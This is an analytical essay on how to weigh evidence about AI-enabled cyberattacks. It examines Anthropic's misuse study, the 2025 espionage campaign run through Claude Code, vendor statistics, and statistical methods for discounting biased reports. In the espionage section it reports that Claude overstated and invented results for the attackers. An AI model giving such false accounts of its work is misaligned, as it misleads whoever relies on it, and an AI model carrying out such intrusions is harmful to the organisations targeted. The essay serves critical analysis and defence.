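In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the users. The team chose these accounts from the larger number banned in that period because it knew enough about them to classify what their users had done.

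The team summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' techniques. This yielded 13,873 recorded actions, about 17 per account. The median account used 16 different techniques, so an "action" is probably one technique used by one account, no matter how many times. It does not necessarily mean that anyone was attacked. Two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to write malware, and 54 used it to move between machines inside a network.

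Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seems, how much Claude helped with the harm the user wanted to do, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. They chose to add these components instead of multiplying them, so that somebody who builds working malware still scores highly when no victim is known. That makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but not for estimating expected harm, because an attack with no chance of success adds nothing to expected harm. They state that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

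The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), leaves out that caveat and concludes that attackers are using AI "in ways that make them more dangerous".

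Better detection could have produced the whole increase. In the invented example below, the same 1,500 malicious accounts are active in both periods, but Anthropic gets better at catching the riskier ones.

| | Active in each period | Caught in first half | Caught in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Medium risk or higher | 500 | 100 (20%) | 250 (50%) |
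| Share at medium risk or higher | 33% | 33% | 56% |

Anthropic changed its detection during the study. It found a major espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, around the start of the study's second half, and responded by improving its classifiers for cyber misuse. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise this change explains.

The cut-off between "low" and "medium" may also make a small change look large. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of only about six points in the average would move the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. Other results in the study suggest a modest shift. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the most common techniques hardly changed. Searching for accounts inside a network, which usually means the attacker has already broken in, became 8.9% more common.

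A share of banned accounts also doesn't measure how often attacks happen. An attacker may open several accounts, or be banned before attacking anyone. The count leaves out attackers who use another company's model or whom Anthropic fails to notice. The share can also rise while the number of accounts at medium risk or higher falls. If 532 of the 832 accounts belonged to the first half and 300 to the second, that number would have dropped from 178 to 168.

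### The espionage campaign of 2025

The group behind the espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, who used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. The hackers therefore had to check its claims.

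Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. At the peak, the system carried out several operations per second, which is good evidence that software was issuing the commands but weaker evidence for a percentage, because the percentage depends on what one counts. In the two examples for which Anthropic gives times, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes, and for 2 to 6 hours while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. AI's share of the working time was therefore somewhere between 86% and 99%. Its share of the important decisions would be much lower, since people chose the targets, approved the break-ins and decided what to steal.

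The total is also uncertain because Anthropic could see only what the hackers did through Claude. Anything they did by hand or with other tools is missing, and leaving out human work makes AI's share look larger.

Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it does not measure uplift. An AI that sends 10,000 scam emails does nearly all the sending, but a criminal could have used an ordinary mailing program instead. The right baseline is what the same hackers could have done with their usual tools, and much of this campaign ran on existing open-source software. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% hard to accept and thought that existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient.

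Other academics who spoke to Live Science also doubted parts of the account but were still concerned. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many details were plausible but the AI's autonomy was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, called the attacks trivial but was worried that AI had largely coordinated them.

Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's paper on an AI cyberattack. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders use to look for the same intruder. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor of Anthropic, questioned the motive for the disclosure, suggesting that it served people who wanted "regulatory capture".

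Later reports support the general picture better than they support the percentage. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes a different group, discovered in early 2026, that used AI tools at several stages of real intrusions. CrowdStrike also mentions operations run through Claude Code with little human oversight, but says attackers had not adopted such methods at scale. CrowdStrike may have been repeating Anthropic's account, so its report may not be independent confirmation.

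By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the 2025 operating model had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected Russian spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, and suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. In one theft by a suspected affiliate, AI agents did nearly all of the collecting of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had separately described part of the Russian group's method in July. Microsoft's account helps confirm the thefts, but not how much AI contributed to them.

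These cases are also a poor guide to how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and says they aren't typical. The company defines uplift as the harm caused with AI beyond what would have occurred without it, and assesses it through speed, scale and depth. But a case study shows only what happened with AI, so an investigator has to estimate what would have happened without it. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. Its safeguards may have kept attackers away, or attackers may have used those models without being caught.

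### Unit 42's fastest intrusions

Security companies that investigate break-ins can at least measure what happened to the victims. Palo Alto Networks summarizes more than 750 major incidents in its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026). The company writes that attackers in the fastest cases went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes, four times faster than the year before, and it attributes this to AI.

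According to the company's press release, reposted by KBI.Media as *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. This is far better evidence about criminals than Unit 42's 25-minute staged attack, because the intruders and victims were real and the company compared cases from two years. It supports the claim that fast intrusions are becoming more common.

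The change involves fewer cases than "four times faster" suggests. In Unit 42's 2024 cases, 19% of thefts took less than an hour. In the newer cases, 25% took 72 minutes or less. The share completed within 72 minutes therefore rose by at most about six percentage points. The time for the fastest quarter fell sharply because this small rise was enough to move the 25% cutoff from the slower thefts into the fast ones. The median theft still took two days, although Cybersecurity Dive reported that attacks were "on average four times faster".

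The comparison also can't isolate AI as the cause. Extortion that relies on encrypting files fell by 15%, and more criminals went straight to stealing data. Weaknesses in passwords, accounts and permissions played a material part in nearly 90% of investigations. A gang that starts with a working password will steal data sooner, whether or not it uses AI. Palo Alto Networks itself found that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage helped the attacker in more than 90% of cases.

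Unit 42's cases are a selected group because, according to Unit 42 (2026), every one had escalated until the victim's security team called for backup. Better defences could therefore make attackers look faster. Suppose that 100 intruders all cause a major incident, and 20 of them are fast. If defenders learn to stop 30 of the 80 slow ones before they do much damage, the fast intruders' share of cases rises from 20% to 29% (20 of 70), even though no intruder has become faster.

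Attackers were also getting faster before chatbots became popular. CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the time a criminal intruder takes to move beyond the first machine. The annual average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, and nearly all of 2022 came before ChatGPT's release. It then fell to 62 minutes in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The last drop, 40%, was the largest in percentage terms, as one would expect if AI had begun to help. But the 2022 drop shows that other causes can also speed attackers up, and those causes may still have contributed in 2025.

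### How CrowdStrike counted an 89% rise

CrowdStrike's best-known figure from the same year is an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". That phrase describes the attackers, so an attack counts if the group behind it uses AI, even if the group didn't use AI in that attack. The withdrawn paper on ransomware relied on a similar shortcut. In its chapter on AI, CrowdStrike doesn't define an AI-enabled adversary, give the number of attacks in either year or explain whether it counted the same groups in both.

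The last omission could account for most of the increase. Suppose four groups known to use AI made 100 attacks in 2024. In 2025 they make 110, and CrowdStrike learns that three other groups, which made 79 attacks that year, have also started using AI. The count rises from 100 to 189, an increase of 89%. But if those three groups also made 79 attacks in 2024, the seven groups went from 179 attacks to 189, an increase of less than 6%.

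Even if CrowdStrike did follow a fixed list of groups, a reader would still need to know how much attacks by groups that don't use AI grew. If those attacks rose by 80%, an 89% rise among groups that use AI would mean little. High activity could also be why a group is counted as using AI, since investigators have the most opportunities to discover AI use in the busiest groups.

CrowdStrike is more cautious about what AI does for attackers, concluding that it mainly improves existing methods. It also says that less skilled attackers often make mistakes because they can't recognise errors in AI output. One of its examples is an attack on Ukraine, presumably counted in the 89%, in which Russian state hackers used malware that queried a language model while it ran. CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness over traditional malware.

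Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* does not make this distinction. It opens by stating that the number of AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled, which CrowdStrike did not claim.

### Police, insurers and criminal forums

Police and insurers count losses whether or not anyone suspects AI was involved, so their totals should rise if AI causes a lot of additional crime. Lukošiūtė and Swanda used the FBI's complaint figures this way and found no notable rise in phishing in 2023.

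Annual totals of reported losses can reveal only large effects. If losses normally vary by 15% from year to year, a 10% increase due to AI will not stand out. Totals may also rise because people become more willing to report fraud or a new law requires companies to report it. Insurers check claims before paying them, but claims records leave out the uninsured. Insurers may also overstate the risk to sell policies, though an insurer that misjudges it loses money or customers.

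Criminal forums could show whether attackers are adopting AI, and university researchers who study them have less to gain from an alarming answer than security companies do. But what people discuss is an unreliable measure of what they use. In CrowdStrike's count of forum posts from 2025, ChatGPT was by far the most discussed model, mainly because it was popular with everyone. Mentions rose when companies released new models or ChatGPT stopped working. Models built for crime, such as WormGPT, came up far less. The count also included posts by people who weren't criminals, and successful criminals have good reason to say little about their methods.

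### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that AI had helped to find. Many in the security industry expected criminals to exploit the flaws, together named PHP2Shell, on a huge scale before website owners could install the fixes. This gave an unusual chance to compare a widely feared attack with what followed.

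Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell began at once. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet worked. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, reported requests from 1,187 internet addresses over the first five days. The number of new addresses stayed at about 130 a day from Friday to Sunday. CrowdSec's conclusion that there had been no mass exploitation deserves some extra weight, because the company sells protection against such attacks and so has a commercial incentive to overstate them.

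On 23 October Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but two days later it withdrew the link because it couldn't confirm how the attacker had got in. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes this retraction and a researcher's record of 35 successful attacks on decoy servers. The researcher had deliberately set up the decoys to favour attackers, so the 35 attacks show that the method can work but not how often it would work elsewhere.

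Small-scale confirmed damage followed. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported on 29 October that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Another company, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, called that campaign AI-enabled and said it had two dozen targets. The attackers had to combine the PHP flaws with another weakness to gain full control. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported more than 22.6 million potentially affected systems exposed to the internet, but no compromised WordPress sites.

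These figures can't be combined into a meaningful success rate because they count different things. Cloudflare and CrowdSec counted attempts against their own customers, Dream investigated one campaign, and the 22.6 million may include systems that nobody attacked. The ratio of two dozen to 22.6 million, about one in a million, therefore doesn't measure the chance that an attempt succeeds or that an exposed system is compromised. Stealthy intrusions may also be discovered only months later.

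By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The limited damage alone can't settle this, because the flaws were harder to exploit than people had feared and website owners also hurried to install fixes, while some Japanese banks went offline. Trail of Bits, a security company, reported that it had an unreleased exploit that worked on ordinary configurations. If criminals had obtained something similar while most systems remained unpatched, the original warnings might have proved right. Treating every averted disaster as a false alarm underestimates the value of precautions, but always crediting the precautions makes it impossible to identify warnings that were wrong.

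### What the absence of a catastrophe can rule out

Records of misuse are least informative about very rare, very harmful events. Suppose that each of n independent attempts has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none does is

(1 − p)^n

To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this expression equal to 5% and solve for p. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the answer for large n is approximately

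p = 3 ÷ n

If n attempts at misuse have produced no catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per attempt is about 3/n. After 100 such attempts, the chance could still be as high as 3%, and after 10,000 it could be 0.03%. However long the clean record is, it remains compatible with an average of three catastrophes over the next n attempts.

Finding n, the number of useful trials, is harder. If all 832 accounts in Anthropic's study counted as attempts and none led to a catastrophe, the bound would be 0.36%. But most of those users were probably not trying to cause anything so serious. Anthropic also banned them, possibly before they had finished, and we can learn little from an interrupted attempt about what would have happened without the ban. So n could be close to zero. The same problem applies to the biological misuse that Anthropic reported disrupting in September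 2026.

Counting years instead of attempts avoids the need to know how many people tried, but it leaves very few trials. Four years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 53% on the yearly risk. (This uses the exact formula, because the 3 ÷ n approximation is poor with so few trials and would give 75%.) The bound also assumes that the risk stayed the same throughout. The AI of 2026 can do far more than the AI of 2023, so a year without a catastrophe in 2023 is weak evidence about the risk in 2027.

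Events missing from the record can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that each attempt costs its victim $50,000 and has a one-in-10,000 chance of also causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is then $1.05 million per attempt. A record of 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case averaging its losses would give $50,000 per attempt, one twenty-first of the expected harm.

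## Calculating how far a vendor result should move an estimate

Records of misuse leave a wide range of risks open, so an analyst usually starts from a rough estimate and revises it when a vendor publishes something new. The size of the revision depends on the likelihood ratio. The rule, which Milgrom (1981) uses in *Good News and Bad News* to define what makes news good or bad, is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

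Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has created a high risk of some kind of attack, which gives prior odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A vendor then publishes an alarming result. If the probability of the vendor publishing such a result was 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio raises them to 0.375, a probability of about 27%. If the two probabilities were instead 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio would be 9 and the odds would rise to 2.25, a probability of about 69%.

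The two cases differ in how likely the vendor was to publish the report if the risk was low. Readers seldom find this in the report, whose wording could be identical in both cases.

Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this with a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* The coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the two are initially equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky notes that the right conclusion could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If the speaker picked those three before flipping, the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker mentions every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6%. If the speaker picks three heads at random whenever there are at least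 three, the chance is 59%.

### The publication filter in numbers

Selective publication can reduce the likelihood ratio of an alarming result from 9 to about 1.5, even if every test is honest. Suppose that each test gives an alarming result with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low, a ratio of 9. The vendor runs n independent tests and publishes one alarming result if it gets any. The chance that it has something to publish is 1 − 0.1^n if the risk is high and 1 − 0.9^n if it is low. For n = 10, these chances are about 1 and 0.65, a ratio of about 1.5.

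| Tests run | Chance of publishing if risk is high | Chance if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 5.2 | 57% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 41% | 2.4 | 38% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 65% | 1.5 | 28% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 88% | 1.1 | 22% |

A reader who assumes one test when there were ten will estimate 69% instead of 28%. Real tests of one model tend to succeed or fail together, so the ratio would probably fall more slowly than in the table. The full tally would also be far more informative than the one published success. If the vendor revealed that nine of its ten tests were alarming, for example, the risk would almost certainly be high.

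A vendor's failure to publish results can also move an estimate. If the vendor would publish with probability 0.9 when the risk is high and 0.6 when it is low, the probabilities of not publishing are 0.1 and 0.4. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.25, and an analyst who starts with a 20% probability that the risk is high should lower it to about 6%. This works only if the analyst knows that the vendor ran the tests.

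### What readers can infer from silence

Milgrom's model of a sale shows how informative silence can be. A salesman can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them, and the buyer can tell when he is hiding something. In equilibrium the buyer assumes that any hidden fact is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the same reasoning, known as unravelling, for many firms. The firm with the best news discloses it. Readers then know that the silent firms don't have the best news, so the firm with the second-best news has a reason to disclose too, and so on.

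For a security company, the best news is an alarming finding. If customers knew about every test, they could take a company's silence as a sign that its results were reassuring. In practice they don't know, and several of the model's other conditions fail as well:

- Publishing may be costly, or there may be nothing to publish. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) explain that readers then have to give a silent company some benefit of the doubt, and that some companies use this to hide poor results.
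- Tests are sometimes inconclusive. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who knows that a product is bad stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish this seller from one whose test failed to give an answer.
- The company may not know what its audience wants to hear. An AI developer's customers may like a strong hacking result that its regulator dislikes, so its silence has no single meaning.

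Readers may also fail to infer bad news from silence when they could. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Someone who buys security software because of a frightening report rarely gets that feedback.

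Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This rule can fail for the handful of cases in a vendor's report, because the vendor may have chosen them for other reasons. In February 2025, Unit 42 illustrated the speed of intrusions with three cases, one of which took 18 hours. The rule would imply that every other case took at least 18 hours, but by Unit 42's own figures about a fifth of that year's thefts took less than an hour. Perhaps the victims in the three cases had agreed to publicity, or their stories were easier to tell.

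When someone with every reason to make a strong case makes a weak one, that is evidence that they had no stronger case to make. Replying to comments on his essay, Yudkowsky argued that a listener's belief should rise while a hired advocate keeps producing good points, then fall when the advocate stops, because the listener now knows that there are no more. Palo Alto Networks has had hundreds of real intrusions to draw on and an obvious interest in naming one that took 25 minutes. It hasn't named one, which is a small reason to think that it had few good examples, though client confidentiality could also explain this.

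Competition between vendors is a limited check on their claims. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a reader who understands the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition to get at the facts. For a reader without that understanding, competition is generally not enough, but it can help greatly if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Security companies all gain from alarm, so none of them has much reason to publish what the others leave out. When a developer defends its model against a security company's claim, their interests are more opposed, and each has reason to look for what the other omits.

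The filter can also hide danger. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that has verified evidence of a hazard and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders, but it may also reveal the laboratory's progress to a rival and prompt the rival to speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose, so they stay silent more often. In one numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find a hazard are technically advanced. Only 18% of these publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others, so advanced laboratories issue 60% of voluntary warnings. They would issue 70% if publication were compulsory.

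In Ding's model, the hazard is equally real either way. More important for estimating misuse risk, 82% of the advanced laboratories in the model say nothing about a danger they have confirmed. The model is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, but the rivalry it describes is familiar. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". An analyst who assumes that every vendor exaggerates would make the wrong correction for a developer that had reason to keep quiet.

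### Correcting and pooling estimates

A likelihood ratio suits a hypothesis that is either true or false. To estimate how many times faster AI makes an attacker, an analyst instead needs to combine estimates of a quantity. Medical statisticians have a method for doing this when the studies are flawed. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) write down the target question, then imagine an ideal version of each study, with the same aim but no flaws in execution. Differences between the real study and its ideal version cause internal bias, and differences between the ideal version and the target question cause external bias.

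For each internal source of bias, assessors ask what effect the study might have shown even if the treatment did nothing. For Unit 42's staged attack, they would ask how large a speed-up the company would have reported if AI had not helped at all. As calculated earlier, that speed-up could be twofold or 24-fold, depending on how long the same team would have needed without AI.

The assessors give each bias an expected size and a variance, which expresses how unsure they are. The calculation is then

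adjusted estimate = reported estimate − expected bias

total variance = sampling variance + variance of the bias

weight = 1 ÷ total variance

The pooled estimate is the weighted average of the adjusted estimates. For multiples such as "100 times faster", the analyst does these calculations on the natural logarithms of the estimates, so subtracting a bias is equivalent to dividing the multiple by a factor.

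In an invented example, a vendor reports a 100-fold speed-up on one hacking task. The assessors expect the vendor's comparison to have exaggerated the gain by a factor of 10, with a 95% range of 1 to 100. That uncertainty has a variance of 1.38, and a sampling variance of 0.15 brings the total to 1.53. A trial of the same task reports a 2.2-fold speed-up. The assessors don't expect the trial to be biased in either direction but allow for an error of up to a factor of four, which has a variance of 0.50. A sampling variance of 0.24 brings the total to 0.74.

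| | Vendor | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reported speed-up | 100 | 2.2 |
| After removing the expected bias | 10 | 2.2 |
| Natural logarithm | 2.30 | 0.79 |
| Total variance | 1.53 | 0.74 |
| Weight | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| Share of the total weight | 33% | 67% |

The weighted average of the logarithms is 1.28, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 3.6. Its 95% interval runs from 0.9 to about 14, so the data don't quite rule out that AI makes no difference. If the analyst had considered only sampling error, the vendor would have received 62% of the weight and the pooled estimate would have been about 23. (Turner and colleagues also allow for unexplained differences between studies, but that term is close to zero here.)

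The next table shows how much the calculation depends on the assessors' judgment. Each row assumes a different expected bias in the vendor's figure, and each column assumes a different degree of uncertainty about that bias.

| Expected exaggeration | Sure to within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| 3 times | 16 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
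| 10 times | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 30 times | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Assessors who treat the bias as precisely known can get almost any answer from 1.2 to 36. If they instead allow for being unsure within a factor of 100, they get an answer between 2.0 and 3.4 whatever bias they expect, because the calculation then relies mostly on the trial. Overconfidence about the discount can therefore distort the estimate more than choosing a somewhat wrong discount.

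Turner and colleagues developed the method on eight studies, only one of them a randomised trial, of an injection for pregnant women whose blood type can endanger later pregnancies. The pooled odds ratio for the harmful immune reaction was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46) before adjustment for bias and 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) after. The estimate hardly changed, but its variance almost tripled. The largest study lost the most information. Adjusting for only some of its biases left it with about a quarter of what it had, because recruiting more patients reduces sampling error but not bias.

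### Different quantities and repeated sources

Averaging makes sense only if the studies measure the same thing. Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues (2022) define meta-analysis in *A robust Bayesian bias‐adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty* as combining studies with the same target endpoint. The invented speed-ups above meet this condition by assumption. Real figures with similar values don't, so their average would be meaningless whatever bias we assumed. Unit 42's 100 comes from comparing a laboratory attack with the median real intrusion, while the 2.2 in RAND's trial comes from comparing the times of novices who finished a challenge.

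Some mismatches are easy to fix. An analyst can convert the odds ratio from the trial by Zhang and colleagues to a ratio of success rates before comparing it with other such ratios. When two studies measure different steps of an attack, or one measures success and the other measures the number of attempts, the analyst should enter each result in its own place in the formula for expected harm.

The same evidence can also be counted more than once. Turner and colleagues started with eleven studies but dropped two because they used the same group of untreated women as an earlier one. Duplication is harder to spot in the security industry because companies don't always name the source when they repeat each other's numbers. For example, the 54% click rate in reports from CrowdStrike, Microsoft, PC Gamer and Simbian comes from a single experiment.

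Counting repeats of one finding as independent evidence quickly inflates an estimate. Five independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 1.5^5, or about 7.6, which would raise a belief of 20% to 65%. If all five repeat one finding, the ratio is still 1.5 and the belief should rise only to 27%. Repeats distort pooled estimates too. Entering the vendor's result five times in the example above would raise its share of the weight from 33% to 71%, and the pooled speed-up from 3.6 to 6.4.

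Separate studies can also share a bias. Suppose ten vendors each stage their own attack and compare a laboratory run with real break-ins. Averaging their results reduces the sampling variance from 0.15 to 0.015 but leaves the bias variance at 1.38 if all ten have the same bias. The total variance falls only from 1.53 to about 1.40. An analyst who treated the ten as independent would calculate a total variance of 0.15 and give the vendors about nine times too much weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such correlations between studies, and that the results probably deserve less weight than they gave them.

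### Why a zero weight is rarely right

Few vendor results deserve zero weight, even though there are many ways to overrate them. Unit 42's staged attack, for example, is still some evidence of capability. Zero is the correct weight when a result has a likelihood ratio of 1, as with the click rates from Simbian's phishing model.

Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to reject any evidence one dislikes. He thinks the excuse is especially weak for readers who already know a subject well, because an opponent's one-sided case gives them no reason to expect new facts on their own side.

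Excluding a study is also a strong judgement about those that remain. The British appraisal that Turner and colleagues reanalysed had based its main conclusion on the two studies that seemed most relevant, but bias adjustment affected those two most. An analyst who discards every vendor result and relies on one academic trial of 2025 chatbots risks a similar mistake, because the trial's age is also a source of bias.

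### Is the discount just an opinion?

The factor of 10 is a judgement, and a sceptic could choose 100 or a salesman 1 to get the answer they wanted. Turner and colleagues argue that analysts can't avoid such judgements, because using a figure unchanged assumes that its bias is exactly zero. Stating the discount at least lets others dispute it.

Turner and colleagues also tested how much the choice of assessor mattered. Four people judged the biases separately, and their judgments gave pooled odds ratios of 0.25, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because the four were the paper's own authors and had agreed on a checklist of flaws beforehand. Assessors of AI misuse would probably disagree more, since nobody has measured most of the biases involved. Turner and colleagues recommend four or five assessors from different disciplines, approved in advance by the interested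 parties. Where possible, the assessors should not know the study's results, so that nobody can pick a discount to cancel an unwelcome number. That would be hard to arrange here, because nearly all security experts have probably heard of the 25-minute result.

Medicine has some data to guide these judgements. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* cites a comparison across 228 meta-analyses, in which poor randomisation and a lack of blinding were each associated with an exaggeration of roughly 10% on average. A correction of that size is far too small for a 100-fold claim made without a control group. Another approach fixes the weight by type of study. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on registries 0.5 and series of individual cases 0.2. Fixed weights leave less room for favouritism, but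 a lower weight only reduces the influence of a figure that is ten times too high, without correcting it.

Often the analyst doesn't need the exact discount. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* calculates how large a bias would have to be to change the recommendation. Suppose a hospital would pay for overnight monitoring if AI made attackers at least three times as fast. In the example above, with the total variance kept at 1.53, the pooled estimate stays above three until the assumed exaggeration reaches about 18-fold. Assessors who favour 5-fold and 15-fold don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both would buy the monitoring. If they can agree only that the exaggeration is between 3-fold and 30-fold, the estimate lies between 2.5 and 5.3, and the hospital's decision depends on a disputed judgement. Raices Cruz and colleagues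 formalise this use of bounds in place of a single guess.

### Acting on weak evidence

Some people object to discounting on principle when the possible harm is a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid, since waiting for good evidence could mean waiting for the disaster. They are right that weak evidence can justify action, and the calculation allows for it. Suppose that misuse will cost $1 billion if the risk is high, and that a precaution would halve this. It saves $500 million if the risk is high and, for simplicity, nothing otherwise, so it is worth buying if

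probability that the risk is high > cost of the precaution ÷ $500 million

If the precaution costs $50 million, the break-even probability is 10%. An analyst who started at 20% should already have bought it, and the decision is the same whether the vendor's report raises the estimate to 27% or 69%. If the precaution costs $200 million, the break-even probability is 40%, which lies between those two estimates, so the decision depends on how the vendor chose what to publish.

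If the possible loss is instead $100 billion, the $200 million precaution pays for itself at any probability above 0.4%. A filtered report with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 would raise an estimate of 0.3% to 0.45%, enough to change the decision. More severe harm justifies acting on weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the report more likely to be true. An analyst who skips the discount because the stakes are high counts them twice, since the 0.4% threshold already reflects the size of the loss.

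The argument is weak at very low probabilities because nobody can reliably tell 0.3% from 0.03%. A vendor can also easily describe a larger catastrophe. If it claims a loss of $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the break-even probability falls a hundredfold, and almost any product looks worth buying. The analyst should therefore take the size of the harm from a source that doesn't sell the remedy.

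Health planners have faced this kind of decision over stockpiling antiviral drugs for an influenza pandemic. The evidence that the drugs helped came from observational studies of hospital patients, and the quality of those studies was disputed. Five reviewers who had not worked on the main study independently estimated its biases for *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions*, using the method of Turner and colleagues. The median of their estimates was then used to correct the drugs' apparent benefit. The planners had reason to decide on poor evidence because a pandemic was possible, but they still discounted that evidence.

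An analyst can also pay for better evidence. In the example with a $200 million precaution and a $1 billion loss, an analyst who puts the probability of high risk at 27% would not take the precaution. If the risk is in fact high, that choice gives up a net saving of $300 million. Knowing the answer for certain would therefore be worth up to 0.27 × $300 million, or about $82 million. No study offers certainty, but the Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so a trial at that price could be worthwhile even with a fairly small chance of changing the decision.

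## What a credible study should report

Much of the discount in a bias calculation covers facts that the vendor knows and the reader has to guess. Unit 42 knows how often its staged attack failed and how much its researchers helped, and a few more sentences in its report could have replaced guesses that span a factor of 100. Existing standards for trials, developers' safety reports and engineering simulations agree on enough to make a short list of what any study of misuse should report:

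- The actor and the task: who is attacking, with what skill, time and money, and which steps they attempt. Otherwise a result about professionals can pass for one about novices.
- A matched baseline. Without one, the multiple mixes the effect of AI with differences between people or targets.
- The source of every human parameter and, for a staged attack, a record of what people did during it. This keeps an assumption from coming back as a finding.
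- All runs, including failures, so that nobody mistakes the fastest of fifty attempts for a typical one.
- The model and the date, including which safeguards were on. Results go out of date quickly, and a filtered model can look harmless when the unfiltered one isn't.
- Uncertainty, as an interval or as the counts needed to calculate one. A ratio that depends on three clicks should not look exact.
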